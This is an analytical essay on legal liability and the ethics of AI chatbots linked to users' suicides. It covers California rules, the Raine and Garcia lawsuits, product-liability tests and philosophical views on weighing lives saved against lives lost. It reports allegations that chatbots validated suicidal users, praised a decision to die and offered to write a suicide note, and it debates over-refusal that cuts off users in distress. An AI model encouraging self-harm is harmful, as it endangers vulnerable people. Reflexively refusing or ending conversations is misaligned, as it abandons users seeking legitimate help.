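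Industry groups reply that legislators keep adding rules before anyone can see how the last ones worked. TechNet and others made this objection in January 2026 to SB 300, a bill to tighten SB 243's rules on sexual content, less than two weeks after SB 243 took effect. They had a point about the lack of evidence, but waiting for it leaves children exposed to harm if the product they are using is dangerous. The industry's argument would be more persuasive if companies published data on what happened to their young users.

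Rules against features that prolong use are a reasonable compromise because they can reduce dependence without removing the chatbot. Teenagers don't need notifications that prompt them to return, for example. Adam's Law requires companies to turn off push notifications and long-term memory for children by default, and to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

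Memory is a harder case. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that it can deepen dependence and sustain delusions across conversations, but can also help a chatbot track a user's progress. Without it, a teenager has to explain their history in every conversation, and the chatbot cannot detect that their messages have grown more hopeless over weeks. Time limits involve a similar trade-off. Two hours a day is ample for most children, but a company that enforced the limit during a crisis would cut off a suicidal teenager asking for help.

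## Wrongful-death suits

A court hearing a wrongful-death suit decides what one company owed to one person, while legislators write rules for a whole product. The best-known suit against a chatbot company concerns Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named Adam's Law. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after his death. By December 2026 no jury had heard their evidence, so the details of Adam's conversations given below are allegations.

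### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents claim that over several months it became his "suicide coach", affirmed his feeling that life was meaningless and helped him plan his death, Courthouse News reports. They also say it offered to draft a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). They argue that the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, was working as OpenAI designed it, to validate whatever a user expressed. In their complaint, they allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in. They amended the complaint in October 2025 to allege that in the year before he died, OpenAI had knowingly relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide.

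*Raine v. OpenAI* contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. One of these alleges a defective design and the other a failure to warn. Two negligence claims allege the same faults. The fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are a wrongful-death claim, for the family's own losses, and a survival action, which is the claim Adam could have brought if he had lived.

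OpenAI first responded publicly in August 2025, when a spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", but did not address the allegations. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he evaded its safeguards. It also accused him of misuse, because OpenAI's terms required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

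Both accounts of the transcript could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times and still offer to write a suicide note. Pointing to the referrals does not rebut the complaint about the other replies. The misuse defence also has a weakness, because manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI now estimates that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. But it published that figure after Adam's death, so the Raines would need to show what the company knew earlier.

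### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The only detailed American ruling on these arguments so far comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following conversations with the company's chatbots. Character.AI asked the federal court to dismiss the case. It argued that the suit resembled failed suits over music, films and video games, and that product liability law does not cover "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in a George Mason University presentation, 2026). In one such case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a 19-year-old to suicide.

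On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific design features. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she also accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) therefore overstates her ruling on speech.

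Her reluctance makes sense, because a song is the same for every listener and the singer knows nothing about them, while a chatbot writes its reply to a person who may have just said that he wants to die. But if a court treated all chatbot output as an unprotected product, the state could punish almost any answer it disliked. It would be safer to limit liability to features and replies for which the law would already hold a person liable. For example, encouraging someone to die by suicide is a crime in California.

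Conway later refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, so no higher court reviewed it. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. The ruling shows that a claim like Garcia's can survive a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge must assume that the allegations are true. Neither the ruling nor the settlement establishes that Character.AI's design was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. A California court also does not have to follow a ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida.

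### Thirty-three cases and nine states

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 12 suits against OpenAI to proceed together in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused the cases, including any argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a judge took over the combined proceeding. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 cases in the proceeding, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

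Not all 33 cases involve a suicide. Of the first 12 plaintiffs or groups of plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin sued over harm to themselves. The others include the mother of Austin Gordon, who died at 40. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows what he and ChatGPT discussed but is weak evidence of how the conversations affected him.

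State governments are suing too. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite suicides, violence, and bad medical and tax advice, and they object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+.

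A state that sues over deceptive claims usually does not have to prove that the product caused any particular death. The state instead compares what OpenAI promised with what OpenAI knew. OpenAI could lose if it had told parents that ChatGPT was safe for children while holding evidence that it was not, even if ChatGPT saves more people than it kills. A company can avoid this kind of liability by describing the risk honestly, without changing the product.

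### How courts judge a design

The families' claims use several legal tests, and they treat the product's benefits differently.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Do benefits to other users count? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Yes, in deciding what care was reasonable |
| Defective design, consumer-expectations test | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this caused the harm | No |
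| Defective design, risk-utility test | In California, that the design caused the harm; the company must then justify the design | Yes, if a safer design would lose them |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have helped | Very little |

Negligence concerns the company's conduct. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L*. If a review team costing $5 million a year would prevent one death a year, and a court valued that death at $10 million, leaving the team out would be negligent. Britain's ALARP test could require the team even if it cost $15 million a year.

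The consumer-expectations test is the closest product law comes to zero tolerance. The Raines rely on it, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and no expert is needed to show that parents do not expect a homework tool to offer to write a suicide note. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where users know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Few people have a settled expectation about how a language model should behave after three months of increasingly despairing messages, so a court would probably use the risk-utility test for that kind of failure.

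California set out its version in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for users. Many other states instead require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

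Benefits to people like Scout Stephen count under that last factor. In the invented example from earlier, 190 of 100,000 at-risk users die in a year with today's chatbot, 200 with no chatbot and 175 with a safer one. OpenAI could not defend today's design by pointing to the ten deaths it prevents, since the safer one prevents 25. But if the only alternative were to end every conversation in which a user mentions suicide, and this raised deaths to 195, the people whom today's chatbot helps would be a good reason not to call its design defective.

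The petition by the families' lawyers to combine the cases shows how hard it can be to separate ChatGPT's harmful features from its helpful ones. It lists constant availability, human-like manners, long-term memory and excessive agreement among the dangerous features, yet Stephen turned to ChatGPT partly because it was available when her therapist was not. Users like her would probably lose little if ChatGPT stopped agreeing excessively, but closing it at night could harm them a great deal. A jury should therefore weigh each feature separately.

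Adam's parents point out that when he was using ChatGPT, OpenAI already had software to block requests for copyrighted material. They say it could have used similar tools to stop dangerous conversations, redirect the user or alert a human reviewer, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The copyright software is good evidence that intervention was technically possible. It is weaker evidence about how intervention would affect other users, because mistakenly refusing to reproduce a song harms them much less than mistakenly interrupting a conversation.

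National Law Review raises a different difficulty, which is that the faulty part of a model is hard to find. No programmer wrote the reply that a family objects to, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But a court does not need to find the faulty part. Experts can run two versions of a model on the same conversations and compare the replies, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. California courts admit later improvements as evidence in strict-liability cases, though not to prove negligence. The Raines would still have to answer the argument that OpenAI could not have built the better model in time.

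Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". In lawsuits over social media, some judges have accepted the defence that a platform is a service, while others have examined each feature to see whether it resembles a product. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can't rely on the two tests for defective design, but they can still claim negligence.

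### When the person was already suicidal

A family that proves a chatbot was defective must also show that the defect caused the death. In California, the defect must have been a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat his parents' claim. But a defect is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI's answer amounts to saying that Adam would have died anyway, which makes him "doomed" rather than "killed" in the terms used earlier.

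The standard of proof is "more likely than not", which is far lower than scientific certainty. Statistics can sometimes meet it without any evidence about the individual. If a product multiplies a risk by *R* and never prevents the same harm in anyone, it caused (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among its users. This share exceeds one half when *R* is greater than 2, a threshold that some American courts have adopted. The relative risk of suicidality for children on antidepressants was 1.95, which gives 49%, so even that unusually good evidence would fall just short of the standard in a single child's case.

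Nobody has a value of *R* for ChatGPT. If it prevents more suicides than it causes, *R* is below 1 and the formula cannot help a family prove causation. ChatGPT could still have caused a particular death, just as an air bag killed Alison Sanders even though air bags saved adults. The families will have to rely on transcripts, witnesses and experts on suicide.

Some transcripts will be better evidence of how the chatbot behaved than of what caused the death. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it replied with a farewell that praised him. Almost any rule for outputs would forbid that reply, but if he had already decided, it may have come too late to change what happened. His family's case does not depend on that message alone, because they also allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness that led to his death, according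 to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

Another obstacle is that courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice (a "superseding" or "intervening" act) that breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a merely careless defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have refrained, but can be liable if the wrong produced an impulse the person could not control. The court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious distress. This may be one reason the Raines now accuse OpenAI of deliberate misconduct, although knowingly weakening a safeguard is different from intending to distress a particular user.

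The law also makes an exception for those, such as psychiatric hospitals, who have taken charge of someone they know to be suicidal. A 1988 California case suggests that a chatbot is not in that position. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, had received counselling from pastors at his church before he died by suicide, and his parents said the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer. It pointed out that hospitals control a patient's surroundings, and worried that such a duty would discourage people from seeking help for fear that what they confided could get them committed.

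*Nally* helps OpenAI more against the claim that ChatGPT should have alerted Adam's parents than against the claim that it encouraged him, because the pastors were accused of failing to act. A company also sells its product and can study millions of conversations, while the pastors were volunteering advice to one young man. The most defensible boundary may be close to Freedenthal's, under which a company is liable for what its chatbot actively does to a suicidal user, but is liable for failing to rescue the user only if a statute or its own promises made rescue its responsibility.

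Under the long-standing "eggshell skull" rule, a defendant cannot escape liability for harm it caused or worsened just because the injured person was already vulnerable. An illness that made Adam easier to harm is therefore no defence in itself, though it may reduce the damages. A jury may also assign part of the blame to others.

### Whether liability makes chatbots withdraw

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, expect lawsuits to make chatbots worse for the people the suits are meant to protect. Miers teaches law at the University of Akron and Yeh is a student there. They argue that no company can prevent every suicide, so if companies are liable for any conversation later linked to a death, they will protect themselves by making chatbots push the 988 hotline at the first sign of distress or end the conversation. Some users already know about the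 hotline and will feel ashamed or dismissed. They think companies will also avoid developing better detection, since a system that recognises danger creates a record that the company knew about it.

They propose considering a liability shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. They also want public money for tools that identify suicide risk, and they oppose applying clinical rules such as mandatory reporting to general-purpose chatbots.

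Invented numbers again illustrate the incentive they describe. Suppose a warm, talkative chatbot prevents 30 deaths a year and causes 10, while a guarded one prevents five and causes one. The warm version saves a net 20 lives and the guarded version four. If each death caused costs $10 million in damages, the warm version costs its maker $100 million and the guarded one $10 million. A perfectly informed jury applying the risk-utility test might clear the warm version, but the company's lawyers have to plan for real juries, who will hear from the family of someone whose death the chatbot caused but not from the people it saved.

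Some families are asking for the behaviour that Miers and Yeh fear. The Habib suit faults ChatGPT for not ending the conversation, and the Raines' original complaint sought an order that would end conversations automatically when a user discussed methods of suicide. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for teenagers while Garcia's case was pending, though legislators and regulators were also pressing the company.

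Yet a conversation that precedes a death does not by itself make a company liable, because the family must also prove that a defect or carelessness caused the death. Most of the conduct alleged in these complaints, such as praising a decision to die or offering to write a note, has no value, so a cautious company could stop it without losing anything useful. The evidence on referrals is mixed. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested were quick to recommend outside help, as Miers and Yeh would predict, but the newer versions stopped recommending it sooner, after a year in which suits against OpenAI had multiplied.

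Lawsuits can also produce evidence that companies would not publish voluntarily. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the families will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and the records of its red teams, the staff who try to make a model misbehave before release. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI discussed how its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A broad liability shield would stop most cases before the families could request any documents. Even without one, a settlement can keep the documents private. Garcia's suit lasted more than a year and ended without a public trial.

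Section 230 is also a poor model for the shield, because it protects a website from responsibility for other people's words, and OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. American law on medical devices offers a better precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most rigorous review are immune from many state lawsuits, so a maker has to provide evidence before it gains protection. A chatbot company could similarly earn protection for a disputed choice, such as continuing to talk after a user refuses a referral, by testing it in a randomised trial and publishing the result. Families could still sue over a reply that encouraged suicide. This arrangement would remove much of the incentive to withdraw without excusing failures that a company could cheaply have fixed.

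### Paying families without proving fault

The United States faced a version of this problem with childhood vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits over alleged injuries led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines, which threatened the supply even though the vaccines saved far more children than they hurt. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme. A tax of 75 cents per dose, or more for vaccines against several diseases, pays for it. Families apply to a special court and don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If the child had an injury listed in an official table within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. The law set the payment for a death at $250,000.

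A similar fund for chatbots would spare families years of litigation over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and would pay the parents of a user whom even a well-designed chatbot had harmed. It would also give companies less reason to fear a helpful conversation that ended badly. But it would be hard to decide whom to pay. A severe allergic reaction minutes after an injection is good evidence that the injection caused it, but a suicide after using ChatGPT is not good evidence that the chatbot caused it, because many users would have died by suicide anyway. The families' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. At the average American suicide rate, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Paying $250,000 for each death would cost about $2.4 billion, or $35 per user, mostly for deaths that had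 nothing to do with the chatbot.

The fund could instead base its presumption on the transcript. It might pay if, in the 30 days before the death, the chatbot had encouraged suicide, helped to write a suicide note or argued against telling someone. Families could check these conditions quickly if companies had to hand over the conversations. But the list would exclude slower or less direct harms, including much of what Mathias Habib's father and Laura Reiley describe.

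A flat tax would also charge a careful company as much per user as a careless one. This matters less in the vaccine programme because the FDA reviews vaccines before they can be sold, but no regulator does that for ChatGPT. A chatbot fund would have to charge each company based on how many prohibited replies independent auditors found, and let families sue a company that had hidden what it knew.

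## Whether lives saved can offset lives lost

A company has to decide in advance whether to offer a product that it expects to cause some deaths, whereas courts and compensation funds deal with deaths after they happen. Suppose researchers had settled every factual question about a chatbot with 100,000 at-risk users. Without the chatbot, 200 of them would die by suicide each year. With it, 100 of those people are saved, but it causes the deaths of 10 others who would otherwise have lived, so 110 die. People who accepted these invented numbers could still disagree about whether the company may offer the chatbot, because they have different views on whether saving one person can make up for causing another's death.

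### The sum and the user's own choice

Consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, would subtract the 10 lives lost from the 100 saved and approve of the chatbot, unless the company could offer a better one. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the same rule in professional risk analysis, where a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, with each outcome weighted by its probability. He grants that the rule suits policies covering many people. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because random variation largely averages out over so many accidents.

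Hansson does not think reason requires anyone to follow the rule, though. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak and only one person who can repair it. The manager can send him in, with a 90% chance that he will die, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to place almost the whole risk on one person.

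The chatbot's risk is spread much more widely, at least if nobody can predict whom it will harm. Each user then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, so their risk of death falls from 0.20% to 0.11%. A user who wanted only to stay alive would choose the chatbot without considering the total number of deaths.

This argument assumes that users care only about the size of the risk. Some might accept a higher risk of dying from their illness to avoid any risk that a machine would talk them into suicide. Hansson makes a similar point about theories based on hypothetical consent, whose defenders have to show that people with different attitudes to risk would still agree. Requiring everyone's actual consent is no easier, because any resident of a town could then veto everyone else's driving.

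### Losses that nobody suffers in total

Many philosophers object that the sum ignores who gains and who loses. A person may sensibly accept pain now for a benefit later, but the 10 people whom the chatbot kills gain nothing from the survival of the 100. John Rawls called this objection the "separateness of persons". *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates it with C. S. Lewis's point that when two people each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain.

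Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, takes this thought further. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who need a fifth each. If the drug were David's own, Taurek argues, nobody could give him a reason to hand it over. Told that five deaths would be worse than one, David could ask, "Worse for whom?", since each of the six stands to lose only one life. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, and would do the same if there were 50 people on the other side. Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related point in a reply printed with Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She wrote that if a doctor uses the whole drug to save one patient who needs it, none of the others has been wronged.

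*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) questions a step in Taurek's argument. Taurek thinks a person may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and infers that a third party may make the same choice for him. Parfit points out that the person would lose his own arm by saving the stranger, while the third party would lose nothing. David's right to keep his drug therefore doesn't show that a doctor with no personal stake may ignore the numbers.

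Taurek does let numbers matter when people agree on a policy in advance. He imagines an island with a volcano, whose inhabitants buy a rescue ship together. If none of them knows where they will be when it erupts, they can all agree that the captain should sail to the larger group, since that gives each the best chance of rescue. This is the same reasoning as the chatbot user's. But if most people live in the north, those in the south know from the start that the ship would go north. They would pay the same for a smaller chance of rescue, so Taurek would expect them to hold out for equal chances, a lower price or some other benefit.

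### Harming and failing to save

Taurek's doctor chooses whom to help, while a chatbot company helps some people and harms others. Philippa Foot's essay gives a reason this difference might matter. She thinks the driver of a runaway tram should steer towards one man instead of five, but a judge must not have an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

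By this reasoning the chatbot company is more like the judge, although it wants nobody to die. In another of Foot's examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a patient whom the staff cannot move. Foot thinks it would be wrong to go ahead, even though the staff do not intend his death and more people would live. She also describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. She says that morality and law would still treat them as murderers, although they did it for money and did not want anyone to die.

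An example near the start of her essay is more favorable to the company. She says most people think it acceptable to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predict that suicides will rise as a result. The pupils share in the benefits of education, and nobody can tell beforehand which of them will die. Most chatbot users are in a similar position, but a suicidal person whom the chatbot urges to attempt suicide is much closer to the patient in the hospital.

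The 10 people in the example may therefore have different complaints. All of them would have survived without the chatbot, but it might have encouraged four to die, while the other six might have gradually stopped talking to friends who would have noticed they were in danger. Foot distinguishes between failing to stop something already under way and removing an obstacle that was holding it back. A chatbot that persuades someone not to confide in his brother removes an obstacle, but one that is simply pleasant to talk to is harder to classify. Foot's distinction therefore provides a moral basis for a rule against encouraging suicide, but not for a rule against every death linked to a chatbot.

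Foot does not rule out that a large enough benefit could justify an injury, but she does not say how large it would have to be. Her examples of the judge and the hospital also do not fit a case in which the same person faces the risk and stands to benefit. A doctor who prescribes a drug with a rare fatal side effect is not sacrificing one patient to save another if nobody knows which patient will react badly.

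### Frick's case for judging risks in advance

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station and is getting very painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss is nearly as bad as his pain. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the example and doubts that most people share the intuition.

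If Scanlon is right, a company cannot excuse a suicide by adding up the convenience of hundreds of millions of people who use its chatbot for work. But in the example of 100 lives saved and 10 lost, there are lives at stake on both sides. Rüger explains that Scanlon allows the larger group to be favoured when the claims on each side are equally strong, which would favour the 100. Foot could reply that the claims are not equally strong, because the claim not to be killed is stronger than the claim to be saved.

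Risk complicates the theory because the company does not know who will have which claim. One version is based on how people will fare afterwards and gives the worst outcome its full weight. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows how strict this can be using the example of air travel. Debris from aeroplanes will eventually injure someone on the ground who never flies, and that injury is worse than any passenger's loss of a trip, so the theory seems to forbid flying. Scanlon considers a more lenient principle, quoted in *Risks and impositions*, which would allow dangerous projects if the people running them take enough care.

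Johann Frick's 2015 paper *Contractualism and Social Risk* defends a different solution, which Rüger sets out in detail. Frick judges a risk before anyone knows the outcome and gives each person's complaint less weight the less likely the harm is. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die.

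Frick would choose the second vaccine. Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives her an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and so would every other child's guardian. If a child died, we could truthfully tell the parents that we had done what was best for that child, given what anyone knew. The company could say much the same to the families of its 10 victims, which is a better defence than telling them that it saved 100 strangers.

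Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's paper. But Frick rejects a third vaccine, which would leave 999,000 children unharmed and fail for 1,000 who could be identified in advance by their genes. The same number of children would die, but nobody could tell those 1,000 that the vaccine was in their interest.

### Victims the company could have picked out

Teenagers could be in the same position as those 1,000 children. Suppose that 10,000 of the chatbot's 100,000 users are teenagers, including all 10 of the people it kills. Without the chatbot, 190 adults and 10 teenagers would die. It saves 98 of those adults and two of those teenagers.

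| Policy | Adults' risk of death per 100,000 | Teenagers' risk of death per 100,000 | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 211 | 100 | 200 |
| Chatbot for everyone | 102 | 180 | 110 |
| Chatbot for adults only | 102 | 100 | 102 |

The chatbot still saves 100 people and kills 10, but it makes each teenager's prospects worse. If the company can keep teenagers out, it should, and the philosophers agree on this because restricting the chatbot to adults also leads to the fewest deaths. They disagree only when the company must offer the chatbot to everyone or to nobody, perhaps because age checks do not work.

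Frick would then compare individuals' complaints. Withholding the chatbot raises each adult's risk by 109 per 100,000, while releasing it raises each teenager's by 80, so the adults have the stronger complaint and the chatbot should be released. But the teenagers would be injured so that adults could get help, which is what Foot objects to. If injuring someone is even 1.4 times as bad as failing to help, the teenagers have the stronger complaint.

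Frick's argument is also weaker when nobody has consented on a user's behalf. It relies on what a guardian would choose for Ann, but in McBain and colleagues' survey, only about one in six young people who had asked a chatbot for emotional advice had told a trusted adult. An adult in a severe crisis may not be able to weigh the risk either. Hotlines often help callers in the same condition, so this alone does not justify refusing to talk to them. But the company cannot treat their acceptance of its terms of service as informed consent.

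Rüger's deeper objection is that under Frick's theory, not knowing who will die can justify letting that person die. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of stronger glass. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, where the glass will stop the bullets but the hostages will be permanently disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires us to protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On Rüger's numbers, letting the villain shoot at that box then gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62 out of 10, compared with 9.52 for the alternative, so Frick's theory requires us to let the person inside die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

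A chatbot company could avoid learning which users its chatbot endangers by never checking which users die. Without a breakdown of deaths by age or illness, it could tell every user that the chatbot would probably make them safer. Frick excuses ignorance when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably be expected to spend. Matching accounts with death records is difficult, but a company that earns billions and already estimates its users' ages has little excuse for not trying.

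*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes avoiding the problem by reducing the weight of complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance of who will be harmed. A teenager whose illness made a fatal reaction certain would then have a full complaint, even if nobody could have known about the illness. This is fairer to the victim but gives the company little guidance, because the company cannot discover such facts about each user. Rüger also doubts that a moral theory should depend on whether objective chances exist.

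Even if the company was right to release the chatbot, it may owe something to those it harms. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to falling debris, an accident with a lifetime risk of one in a million. If losing an arm calls for $1 million in compensation, multiplying that sum by the probability of the accident leaves $1, and Endörfer argues that Frick's approach cannot explain why Jeb should get more. Scanlon's older approach can, because it counts the injury in full. No payment can compensate a user who has died, but the same reasoning is a good moral argument for supporting the user's family without requiring proof that the company was careless.

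### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from individual rights rather than total benefit. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, so whoever imposes a risk has to justify overriding that right. He considers several rules for when a risk is justified. Allowing any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody would let us exploit one person for another's gain. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would stop all road traffic, because strangers' driving endangers people who gain nothing from it.

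People can solve the traffic problem by exchanging risks, since each driver bears risk from the others and gains the right to drive in return. The exchange can also be indirect. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near the factory that makes what she does buy. But a society could expose its poorest workers to great danger and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside it. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of justice, concluding that nobody should have to bear a risk except within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits them.

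The teenagers in the table could object that the chatbot is not to their advantage. Adults gain from it, but they could still object to getting less than a fair share of the benefits if the company kept the revenue and refused to pay for a cheap safeguard. Britain's ALARP test leads to a similar result through different reasoning.

Hansson's rule is weak because it sets no limit on how large the "system" can be. A company could therefore tell a dead teenager's parents that she had also benefited from vaccines and safe roads. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and does not say how large a share is fair. For chatbots, it would be sensible to count only benefits that the company's own products bring to people in the same risk group.

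Barbara Fried doubts that any theory of this kind can avoid adding up benefits across people. She argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that almost all accidental harm comes from ordinary activities that carry some risk, so a theory that refuses to let small benefits to many people outweigh a serious risk to one would forbid all of those activities. Her argument works well against a rule that allows no deaths among a chatbot's users, but less well against a ban on specific replies, because a company can stop its chatbot from praising a decision to die without giving up anything useful.

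### Sunstein's objection to precaution

All these arguments assume that someone knows how many lives would be saved and lost. When nobody does, the strong precautionary principle would favour restriction, but Sunstein (2002) objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that restriction is dangerous too. In the example, releasing the chatbot kills 10 people and withholding it leaves 100 to die, so a regulator who had to avoid every serious possible harm could do neither. Sunstein does accept the weaker view that regulators can act without decisive evidence of harm.

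Defenders of precaution can concede that both choices are dangerous and still cite uncertainty as one reason to treat them differently. Hansson argues that scientists demand strong proof to keep their body of knowledge reliable, and that a regulator would be irrational to ignore every warning that fell short of it. That is true, but early signs of benefit, including accounts like Scout Stephen's, deserve attention too. Uncertainty is a better reason to make the company pay for research than to assume that its chatbot does more harm than good.

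Another possible reason is that death is irreversible, but this applies equally to someone who dies because a chatbot was unavailable. Some policies, however, are easier to reverse than others. A regulator can end a delay within weeks, but withdrawing a companion from people who have come to rely on it may hurt them, as a study of Reddit forums by Do and colleagues suggests. This supports caution before a launch and a more gradual approach afterwards.

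The most persuasive reason is that the company controls the design. Although it cannot prevent its users' illnesses, it can change how the chatbot replies, so it has more options than saving 100 people and killing 10 or doing nothing. A redesigned version that saved 95 people and killed one would leave 94 more people alive than having no chatbot, compared with 90 for the original. Sunstein's objection gives the company no reason to keep the original.

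The choice is harder if the only version that kills nobody saves just 50 people. Zero tolerance would require that version, even though 40 more people would die overall. Someone who prefers it on moral grounds has to believe that killing one person is more than five times as bad as failing to save one. That view is coherent, but people who support a strict rule should say whether they hold it.

### Named victims and the worst off

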